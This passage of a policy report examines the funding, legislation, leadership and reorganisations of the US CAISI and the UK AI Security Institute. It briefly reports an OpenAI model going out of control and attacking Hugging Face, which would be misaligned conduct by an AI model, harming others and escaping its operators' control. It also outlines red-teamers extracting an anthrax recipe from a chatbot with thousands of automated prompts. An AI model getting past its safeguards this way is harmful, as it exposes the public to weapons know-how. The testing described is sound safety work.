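These rates are a poor guide to the institute's chances. Lewis counted agencies, but the institute is a small unit inside one. Kaufman's sample is somewhat closer because it included bureaus within departments. Managers can end a small unit without formally abolishing it by moving its people to other projects. But a unit inside a large, respected agency may escape attention that a separate AI safety agency would attract.

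Both researchers also measured only whether an organisation still existed. The institute survived 2025, just after the kind of turnover Lewis found most dangerous, but a year later it lost its freedom to publish, which neither study's method would detect.

### Ten million dollars a year

Congress gave the institute $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. (A US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.) The 2026 agreement gave NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research but only "up to" $10 million for the institute, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. Those terms allowed NIST to spend less than $10 million on the institute.

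Several other totals are in circulation, and most of them are compatible:

| Yearly figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's allocation in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 |
| $11 million | NIST's starting point for the 2027 budget |
| About $15 million | The 2026 allocation plus half of a two-year loan |
| $20 million | The ceiling in H.R. 9363 |
| $27 million | The administration's request for fiscal 2027 |
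| $100 million | The ceiling in the draft Great American AI Act |

The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the government. Transformer reported in July 2026 that CAISI had received $10 million from the fund over two years, but did not name the second year. NIST's budget lists a $4.3 million transfer for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2025 from the General Services Administration, which houses the fund, but does not link the transfer to CAISI. If NIST has to repay the loan from later budgets, it is less useful than an ordinary allocation.

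The loan probably explains why the Associated Press put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer put it closer to a sixth. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

NIST did not explain why it started from $11 million instead of $10 million. It had added $947,000 to its whole AI budget for pay and prices, which would account for the difference if NIST counted the full increase towards CAISI.

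The administration then asked for another $16 million. About $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. This was the only programme increase in a budget that would cut NIST's funding from $1.85 billion to $854 million, although about two-thirds of that cut would come from removing one-off projects that Congress had added for 2026.

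The new money would fund 34 new posts, including five for AI evaluation scientists and two for offensive cyber specialists. Pay and benefits would account for only about a third of the increase in the first year because NIST expected to fill the posts gradually. Most of the rest would go to contracts, equipment and running costs.

In its April 2026 budget request, NIST set a target of eight published reports on frontier models in 2027 with the increase it sought, or four without it. By June, White House officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, even though the administration was asking Congress to fund more reports.

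Congress had not passed any of its regular spending bills when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). A stopgap law kept the government open until 11 December. Such laws generally continue the previous year's funding, so the institute presumably still received about $10 million a year, plus anything left of the loan.

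The House bill would give NIST's main research account $725 million excluding local projects, just under the $729 million the administration requested. A draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) is dated 12 November. In late November the two parties had still not agreed on overall spending totals, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*.

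### H.R. 9363

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), in the House on 18 June. Its sponsors included Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat. The committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The text prepared for that vote, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would require the commerce secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation (still CAISI) inside NIST within 60 days. The bill does not mention the existing institute, transfer its staff or preserve its agreements with developers. Commerce would presumably turn the existing team into the new centre, but that would be up to the secretary.

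Much of the bill would write into law the tasks that Lutnick set in 2025. The centre would make voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluate American and foreign models, compare American progress in AI with that of foreign adversaries, and support voluntary standards, but it would have no power to regulate. The bill adds radiological and nuclear threats to the cyber, biological and chemical ones on Lutnick's list, and expressly allows classified testing. It leaves out his instruction to resist foreign regulation of American companies and doesn't require political tests of Chinese models, although the director could still choose to run them.

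The White House would have to include the centre's director in any interagency process on AI policy that it convenes. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council. This clause is the most relevant to the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, in which CAISI had only a marginal role. It would put the centre's results in front of officials, but they could still ignore them, and they often make decisions in conversations outside any formal interagency process.

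Security officials also gained some influence over the centre's work. Under the US House draft of 16 June, NIST and the centre's director would have defined which advanced systems the law covered. The later text requires them to coordinate that definition with the director of national intelligence, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House science office.

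The bill would give the secretary three months to appoint a qualified director, but it sets no penalty for missing that deadline. It also sets no fixed term for the director and does not limit the reasons for dismissal, so it would not have prevented the removal of Collin Burns in April.

The director "may" publish evaluations when the director thinks it appropriate. That wording would give the decision to the director and not the White House, but a director who can lose the job at any time is in a weak position to refuse an instruction. The committee's text dropped the June draft's requirement that the centre publish its standards and guidelines. It also required publications to go through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories, as far as the director considers this practical.

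Companies would gain more certainty than the public. The centre would need a developer's consent to release information the developer had provided, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. These protections should make companies more willing to share unreleased models. They could also let companies veto the publication of test results, if a court treated those results as information the company had provided.

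The centre could exchange information and staff with similar bodies abroad, except in countries the US classes as adversaries. That would give its partnership with Britain a legal basis. The secretary would also have to send Congress an annual report on the centre's budget, priorities and staffing gaps, which could help members who have struggled to get answers from Commerce.

The bill authorises $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, which is double the current allocation but $7 million less than the administration requested for 2027. The authorisation sets a ceiling on spending, and Congress must still provide the money in a separate appropriation. A later spending law could exceed the ceiling.

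Obernolte called the amount insufficient. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. Babin supported an increase but did not want to endanger the bill. Transformer's sources said that a House rule kept the bill within a $20 million limit set by the appropriations committee. The lawmakers' stated reasons and the House rule may both have played a part.

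The commerce secretary "may" study whether to move the centre out of NIST, either to another part of Commerce or into a separate agency there. If the secretary did the study, it would have to go to Congress within 30 days. Some lawmakers have privately discussed moving the centre to a different department, such as Energy, State or Defense. They worry that Commerce's job of promoting business could conflict with finding faults in American products. The Energy Department also has supercomputers and long experience of national-security work. But a move would interrupt the small team's work and separate the team from NIST's standards experts, and a security department might publish even less.

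The law would expire five years after it was enacted. If Congress passed it in 2027, it would protect the centre through the next change of president in January 2029, but supporters would need a new law by 2032.

### Recruiting for "tours of duty"

H.R. 9363 would let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules on appointments and pay. Obernolte offered and then withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15. The experts could earn as much as the vice president. By comparison, NIST budgets about $144,000 to $169,000 for each new AI scientist in its 2027 request.

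At a House hearing on 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), supported more resources for CAISI. He told Obernolte that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector, so the government needed an organisation that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. Obernolte repeated that CAISI would need closer to $100 million a year. He pointed to OpenAI's disclosure that week that one of its models had gone out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

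In January, Kratsios supported writing CAISI into law but wanted it to focus on standards. In July, he instead emphasized the importance of testing.

Short tours are a realistic way to hire people who won't accept government pay for a whole career. They also keep the team's knowledge current. But a scientist on a two-year tour might spend all of it in a probationary or trial period, with little protection against dismissal. The institute would have to keep replacing the people who understood its private tests. Many recruits would come from the companies whose models they were testing, and would probably expect to return to them.

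### The rival bills

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much more ambitious discussion draft on 4 June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have the commerce secretary set up the centre directly instead of placing it in NIST. The secretary would still appoint the director. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

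The centre would also license private auditors. Cybersecurity Dive reported that any developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire one, though the developer could ignore the auditor's recommendations. This would give the centre real influence over companies for the first time, and give those companies and the White House much stronger reasons to care who ran the centre.

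The draft combined these powers with a three-year ban on many state laws about AI development, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Transformer judged that the ban was too broad for most Democrats and left the draft almost no chance of passing in this Congress. H.R. 9363 was an attempt to pass the less disputed part separately.

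Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and two colleagues introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February. The bill would give CAISI a legal basis for developing guidance and performance benchmarks, and make it easier for the government to hire AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. An earlier version passed the Senate Commerce Committee in 2024 but never became law.

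Another House bill, H.R. 8516, would direct NIST's director to create the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the text on Bill Sponsor. Congress could therefore pass the bill without funding the institute. Unlike Lutnick's 2025 mandate, the bill includes the safety of AI systems in the centre's purpose.

None of these proposals is known to have become law by December 2026. PolicyRisk's tracker page *AI Security and Innovation Act* still listed H.R. 9363 as in committee in late August, two months after the committee's vote. Transformer reported in July that nobody had formally introduced the Great American AI Act. There is no sign that the Senate bill reached a floor vote.

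Another possible route for supporters was the annual defence authorisation act, a large bill that often carries unrelated measures. Congress passed the 2020 AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend as part of that year's act. The 2027 defence bill was still unfinished in late November, but it is not known to contain any provision for the institute.

Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will have to be reintroduced. The incoming Democratic House may be more willing to fund the institute. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. Trump would still have to sign any bill, but Kratsios's testimony suggests that he might.

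## Britain's institute under three prime ministers, 2023 to 2026

The UK institute has no founding statute either. Ministers created it, renamed it and moved it to another part of government by their own decision. It has still grown under three prime ministers from two parties, while Congress has kept the US institute at $10 million a year.

### From a taskforce to an institute

Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, was prime minister when the work began. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the AI Foundation Model Taskforce on 12 June 2023, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025). Sunak's government later renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce, then relaunched it as the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November.

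Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2023, and the institute was one of its directorates. DSIT's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, opened with AI's potential to increase growth, improve public services and strengthen security. Later ministers made much the same argument when they renamed the institute.

AISI said early on that it had recruited more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It also claimed priority access to the best models. However, in a report before the 2024 election, the House of Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite the agreement reached at Bletchley Park. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused,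 according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

### What Labour kept and what it left undone

Labour won the July 2024 election, and Keir Starmer became prime minister. His technology secretary, Peter Kyle, kept the department, the institute and the people who ran it. Hogarth began a new term as chair that December. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, stayed until autumn 2025, when he took a more senior post in the same department. Matt Clifford, who had advised Sunak on AI, then advised Starmer. Kyle told MPs that the chancellor had raised the department's research budget by 8.5% in real terms, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament.

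Labour also planned to establish the institute in law. In a statement on AI and cybersecurity published by UK Parliament before the renaming, a minister still spoke of strengthening the institute's role. A law could have fixed the institute's purpose and perhaps required developers to submit their models for testing.

Ministers then became vaguer about statutory powers. When asked about them in July 2025, the junior minister Feryal Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems, at the point where people use them. Baroness Lloyd (2025) made the same argument in *AI Security Institute* that October, when a member of the House of Lords asked about binding regulatory functions. Their argument about "most AI systems" does little to settle what should happen to the few very advanced models the institute tests.

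In a parliamentary debate in December 2025, one speaker called it "profoundly disappointing" that the government would introduce no AI bill in that session, and wanted a stronger statutory remit for the institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). The following May, an MP asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, how the government would ensure that companies developed AI responsibly. Narayan named the institute first, then the growth of private AI assurance and regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. In August 2026, he told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing before release if it seemed likely to help, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Testing was still voluntary at the end of November.

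The lack of a statute has probably endangered the institute's existence less than it would in Washington. A British government with a majority in the Commons can usually repeal a law it dislikes, so a founding act would slow a hostile prime minister but probably wouldn't stop one. A more serious consequence of having no statute is that the institute still cannot require access to a model.

### The Munich speech

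Kyle renamed the institute on 14 February 2025 in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. DSIT's record of Hogarth's appointments dates his new title from 10 February, so officials had probably settled on the name before the speech.

Kyle argued in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the new name would match what most people expected such an institute to do. He said its staff were scientists, not politicians, and did not look into freedom of speech or decide what counted as bias. They studied dangers including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility that AI could undermine human control. He reported that models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they tried.

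He also tried to reassure companies, saying that the tests were "not a barrier to market access" and that people would adopt AI faster if the government understood its risks. Four months later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of "censorship" when he renamed the American institute. Kyle may have ruled out work on speech so firmly to protect his own institute from that kind of attack, but he did not give this as a reason.

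Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, to explain the decision. He told her that other DSIT programmes dealt with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination by AI systems. In a written statement the same day, *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on".

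In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle had also claimed that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth supported him, saying the institute had focused on security from the start. But the release also announced a new team on criminal misuse, and in Munich Kyle gave the institute a new instruction to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed. He said Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them in public.

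### What changed in the research

The criminal misuse team was the clearest addition. It works with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. In his speech, Kyle mentioned criminals who had stolen $25 million by imitating bank officials on a live video call. In February 2026 the institute announced a partnership on voice security with ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices. The partnership fits the new interest in fraud, although a different team may be doing the work.

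The institute already worked with the intelligence and defence agencies on some subjects, and Kyle wanted it to do more with them, naming the National Cyber Security Centre and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research body. In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Ilott as interim director. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, this would cement the focus on national security.

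Most of the older research continued, however. The institute had tested biological risks, hacking and safeguards before the renaming, and still did in 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, described four of its experts trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but eventually gave them a recipe after they used a program to send it thousands of questions and prompts. The same group, led by Xander Davies, needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. They reported the weaknesses to the companies, which tried to fix them.

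The institute also kept some research that had little to do with conventional security. It ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published the results in *Science*. A government that wanted the institute to avoid any work related to politics or speech could easily have ended that project.

The AI Security Institute published results about foreign models, despite what Kyle had said in Munich. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 agrees with the institute's finding.

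Kyle's claim was therefore mostly right about the main research but wrong about the institute's duties, which grew. The change was also milder than the one made that June by Lutnick, who dropped the aim of a science of AI safety. Kyle still said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs".

### The case against the new name

Critics were most concerned about the work the institute would drop. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly excluded bias from its own institute's scope. He thought the narrower approach could leave a range of harms unaddressed, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

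The institute's joint reports with its American partner in 2024 had included no tests for bias, so the public lost little that it had been getting. Birtwistle's objection is stronger as a point about access to unreleased models, because the Fairness Innovation Challenge can pay for work on discrimination but does not give anyone such a model to examine. The institute had that access and would now use it for other purposes. Kyle's answer also relied on DSIT to handle the subjects the institute set aside, and a new prime minister abolished DSIT 17 months later.

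Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, worried that the security work itself would be too weak. She welcomed the prospect of research into AI used for defence, because such systems can be hacked and can leak sensitive training data. But she warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could lead to these systems being approved before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships.

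The government had given her reason to worry. On the day of the renaming, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's Claude models in public services. DSIT's Sovereign AI unit arranged the agreement rather than the institute, but both belonged to a department that wanted to attract AI companies and also to find faults in their products. The published results don't suggest that this made the testers lenient. By May 2026 they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Anthropic's. They also depended on those companies for access, which is a separate source of pressure.

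### Burnham abolishes the department

Andy Burnham, also from the Labour Party, replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026. Within days he broke up DSIT. A British prime minister can create, merge or abolish most departments without a new law, which is called a machinery of government change.

Burnham sent science and innovation to an enlarged business department, and digital services to the culture department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. AI strategy and responsibility for getting the civil service to use AI went there too. Burnham also set up an AI Taskforce and gave it a prime ministerial adviser. The official reason for closing DSIT was that technology and innovation underpin every industry and public service rather than being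 separate parts of the economy.

The institute's position in the government became both stronger and weaker. Narayan was promoted and now attended cabinet, though not as a full member (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). He split his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department. But the post of technology secretary disappeared (ITPro, *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*), so the institute no longer had a full cabinet minister whose main job was technology.

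Hogarth, still the institute's chair, objected publicly before the decision was official. "Reorgs like this basically distract departments for a year," he wrote on X, in a post quoted by Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). He counted the institute among the things DSIT was visibly delivering. He also warned, according to the business magazine Raconteur, that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Clifford called the plan a big mistake that would tie up the most senior technology officials at a critical moment. Two industry groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, argued that it would slow the institute's momentum.

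The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, agreed with them. Heloise Dunlop wrote in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that DSIT had just got through the trauma of being set up and would now have to start again. She accepted that the department had struggled for influence at first, but thought Burnham should have given it more support. She also doubted that a move to the centre of government would help, because the Government Digital Service had struggled to change other departments when it was part of the Cabinet Office.

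Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the same think tank, thought less of DSIT. Ball quoted him listing the department's problems as low morale, perpetual restructuring and slow progress on important policies. On this account, the institute benefited from leaving a troubled department. But a complaint about perpetual restructuring is a weak argument for another reorganisation.

### What a reorganisation costs

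The Institute for Government has estimated that each new British department costs at least £15 million upfront, and far more in lost productivity. The obvious costs include new computer systems. A merger can also force the government to raise some people's pay, because civil servants doing similar jobs in different departments often have different salaries. Dunlop put the possible total at hundreds of millions of pounds.

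Hogarth thought a department would lose a year, while industry estimates quoted by Raconteur put the delay at six months. A consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. Times Higher Education's *DSIT’s demise need not be a disaster* cites the Institute for Government's 2010 conclusion that such changes were "usually poorly managed" and "always costly", and argues that Whitehall mergers take years to settle down.

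All of these figures are for whole departments, whereas the institute was a small team that moved intact, keeping its own leaders, tests and agreements with developers. Many of Dunlop's concerns were about policies that now needed three departments to cooperate, such as getting public services to use AI. Testing a model needs much less cooperation. But the institute still relies on its parent department for payroll, recruitment and security clearance, and a delay in any of these could hold up a new recruit for months.

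### The evidence since July

Two weeks after the announcement, it was still unclear where many of DSIT's staff would go, according to Onwurah's committee in Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). The institute's staff knew where they were going because the government had named their destination on 22 July.

MPs also had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. Liam Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September that his committee had asked for one in July and that nobody had confirmed the request for almost two months. The date the institute then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. The reorganisation may have caused the delay, but so may the summer holidays or a busy team, and Byrne did not blame any of them. On 30 November, the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT,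 which no longer existed.

The most important departure was Jade Leung's. She had been the institute's chief technology officer and, since August 2025, the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Nobody has linked her decision to the move. She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as a security adviser to the AI Taskforce, while taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, but the institute lost her daily leadership and its direct link to the prime minister through her.

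The institute was still testing models. It published its joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the week of the reorganisation, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in September. It also gained influence with Burnham. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's directors briefed him on the growing risks, and he asked them to publish the letter on 30 November. They warned that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also believed, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it.

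Burnham argued in the letter for an international agreement on AI during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Downing Street called the subject "AI safety", the term Kyle had removed from the institute's name.

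The letter's publication contrasted with events in Washington, where officials had reportedly told the US institute in June to stop publishing. But Burnham wanted the public to read the letter because it supported his policy, so its publication does not show that the institute could publish a finding that embarrassed him.

It is too early to say whether Hogarth was right about the lost year, which would run until July 2027. So far, the signs of disruption are mostly administrative, and there is no published evidence that testers resigned because of the move.

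### Early access and the White House

The institute's most serious setback of 2026 came from Washington. In April the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had also seen Anthropic's Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

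Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time the company had left the institute out. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told Byrne that no organisation outside the United States had received the model. Later that month, the institute reportedly did not get to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before release either. Politico's sources said the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked the companies not to share these models abroad until American officials had tested them.

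A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Mythos and Astra, unless American officials had finished with those models first or made exceptions. Neither company had confirmed the request when ITPro published its report.

The institute said it was still working closely with the US government and both companies. If the reports are right, though, a change of policy in Washington harmed British testing more than either of Britain's changes of prime minister did. Parliament could require tests before a company sold a model in Britain, but this would solve only part of the problem, because the company could release the model in America first and let British customers wait.

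### Staff and pay

The institute had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to the New York Times article, and more than 100 technical staff that September, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The figures may count different groups, so they don't show that the institute grew over the summer. It was clearly much larger than when it reported 30 technical staff.

The AI Security Institute can offer technical recruits more than the usual civil service salary. They receive a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which they can spend as they like, according to the institute's *Careers*. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, far more than most private employers do. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, whereas other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules.

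H.R. 9363 would let the US institute do roughly this for up to 15 experts. Britain already had the allowance and needed no special law for its institute. Mint reported that many recruits still took a pay cut and that some had other reasons for joining. The institute offers unreleased models to study, plenty of computing power and research free of commercial pressure. Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard-educated American, chose it over a technology job in San Francisco.

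In return, staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint, which also reported that many of them privately want more government intervention in AI. The institute can publish its research, but its scientists have little freedom to speak for themselves.

No figure is available for how many people leave each year. At the top, turnover has been considerable:

| Prime minister | Home department | Minister | Director |
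|---|---|---|---|
| Rishi Sunak, to July 2024 | DSIT | Michelle Donelan | Oliver Ilott |
| Keir Starmer, July 2024 to July 2026 | DSIT | Peter Kyle, then Liz Kendall | Ilott, then Adam Beaumont (interim) |
| Andy Burnham, from July 2026 | Cabinet Office | Kanishka Narayan | Henry de Zoete, joined by Nate Burnikell by November |

De Zoete was director by September 2026, but he may have started under Starmer. By November the institute listed Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Counting Leung, three of its most senior technical leaders had left their original posts. Hogarth, however, chaired the team under all its names from June 2023 until at least July 2026.

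On 23 November, a month after the government promised the institute more money, the institute's careers page listed no open technical jobs. The institute may have been between rounds of recruitment.

### Money

Mint reported that the government gave the institute £240 million in 2025 and that the institute's annual budget was about £66 million. At that rate, the money would last a little over three and a half years. The New York Times put total government backing at £360 million, which probably includes earlier funding.

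At the exchange rate used in that article, £66 million is about $88 million, almost nine times what Congress gives the US institute. But it was only about half of 1% of the £13.9 billion budget of DSIT, the British institute's old department, so a technology secretary could fund the institute generously without making large cuts elsewhere.

In October 2026 the Treasury added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury did not say how many years this would cover. Spread over three years, the money would raise the institute's budget by about 60%. Some of the institute's spending goes to outside researchers and contractors rather than its own team.

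The announcement came two days after governments and companies around the world shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also mentioned recent security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The package also included £165 million for biosecurity and £70 million for a centre to find software vulnerabilities, so the chancellor was funding AI security in general, not just rewarding one team.

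### Why the institute grew

The institute's money allowed it to hire, but does not explain why ministers kept funding it. Its pay arrangements let it compete for people whom an ordinary civil service salary would not attract. Many recruits still earned less than they would have in industry, so pay cannot be the main reason people came.

From 2026 onwards, the institute's useful findings probably strengthened support that already existed. After the institute tested Mythos in April, Kendall told reporters that many other countries wanted to learn from it, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Its advice to Burnham in November also gave him a reason to value it. But the £240 million came a year before the Mythos test, and the October money followed a series of alarming incidents that would have worried ministers anyway.

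Support from both parties best explains the institute's survival. Sunak created it and was still defending its purpose in 2026, when he said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Kyle kept the institute his opponents had created and gave it new work, and the Starmer government then gave it more money. Burnham abolished the department that housed it but moved the institute closer to himself. Each of them could claim it as part of his own policy, whether that was global leadership on AI, national security or an international agreement.

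Britain's changes of government were also much milder for the staff. British civil servants normally stay when ministers change, and no prime minister tried to dismiss the institute's recent recruits. Ilott left the directorship for a promotion, while the White House removed Collin Burns from CAISI after four days. The British institute has never had to work for a prime minister who opposed its purpose, so its growth is little evidence of how well it would resist one. The winner of the next general election, due by August 2029, could close or move the institute as quickly as Burnham broke up DSIT.

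## American contracts and grants for outside experts

One way to protect testing expertise from a hostile government is to pay universities, companies and non-profits to do some of the work. Ministers cannot dismiss experts outside the government, but an administration can stop paying for their work, and in the United States it has several ways to do so.

### How an administration ends a contract

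Most federal contracts let the government end them for its own convenience, without having to show that the contractor did anything wrong. The contracting officer, who is in charge of the purchase, sends a written notice with an effective date. The contractor stops work, cancels its orders with suppliers, hands over whatever finished and unfinished work the government asks for, and submits a claim for its costs. The government pays for the work already done and the reasonable cost of winding up, usually with some profit on the completed part. It does not pay the profit the contractor expected on the rest.

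Suppose an agency ordered 500 biology questions for testing AI models and cancelled the contract after receiving 300. It could probably keep using the 300, depending on the contract's terms on ownership. But it would lose the help of the people who wrote them, who know which questions are flawed and which ones a newer model may have seen in training.

An administration can also let a contract run out. Agencies often commit to a first period and keep an option to extend the contract, commonly a year at a time, on terms already agreed. Only the government can use the option, which it does by notifying the contractor in writing before the current period ends. If it doesn't, the contract ends, and the government owes no settlement because it never promised more than the first period.

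### The rule on grants

Until 2020, government-wide rules gave agencies no general right to end a grant just because their priorities had changed. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that writes those rules, added such a provision that year under President Trump and amended it in 2024 under President Biden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration’s Grant Terminations* (2026).

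The current text of section 200.340 of Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, allows an award to end in four ways. An award can end if the recipient breaks its terms, if both sides agree to stop, if the recipient withdraws, or if the agency ends it under the award's own terms, including when it "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities".

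Agencies treated this as a broad right to cancel, but the wording is narrower. *The Trump administration’s new EO on Federal grantmaking*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott, found at least three limits. The award's own terms must provide for termination, and a general reference to the government-wide rules arguably isn't enough. No other law may forbid the termination. The agency must also determine that the award no longer fits its goals or priorities.

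President Trump set out to remove most of these limits on 7 August 2025. His order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025), told OMB to make all discretionary grants open to termination for convenience. A discretionary grant is one that an agency chooses to award, unlike money assigned by a legal formula. Agency heads had to write this power into future grants and, as far as the law allowed, into existing ones. The order also covers cooperative agreements, so a research partnership with NIST staff would get no special protection if NIST funded it through one.

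The order gave political appointees a larger role at every stage of a grant. They must approve announcements of new funding, use their own judgement on applications instead of routinely following expert reviewers, and check every discretionary award each year against the agency's priorities. The order makes some exceptions, including for awards the Commerce Department makes under the CHIPS Act. A chip manufacturer's Commerce grant could therefore be safer than a university's Commerce grant for testing AI models.

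OMB proposed a rule to carry this out in May 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), an agency could end or suspend an award whenever it decided that doing so was "in the interest of" the agency. The law firm alert *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion, New Compliance Mandates* explains that OMB deliberately modelled this on the government's power to end contracts for convenience.

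Congress delayed the rule through a stopgap spending law, which Trump signed on 2 September and which bars OMB from finishing the rule, or anything substantially similar, through 11 December, as Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026) explains. But in November more than 100 organisations complained to Congress that the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Education Department had proposed matching rules. Four other departments and agencies were trying to put parts of the OMB proposal into their grant policies, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026).

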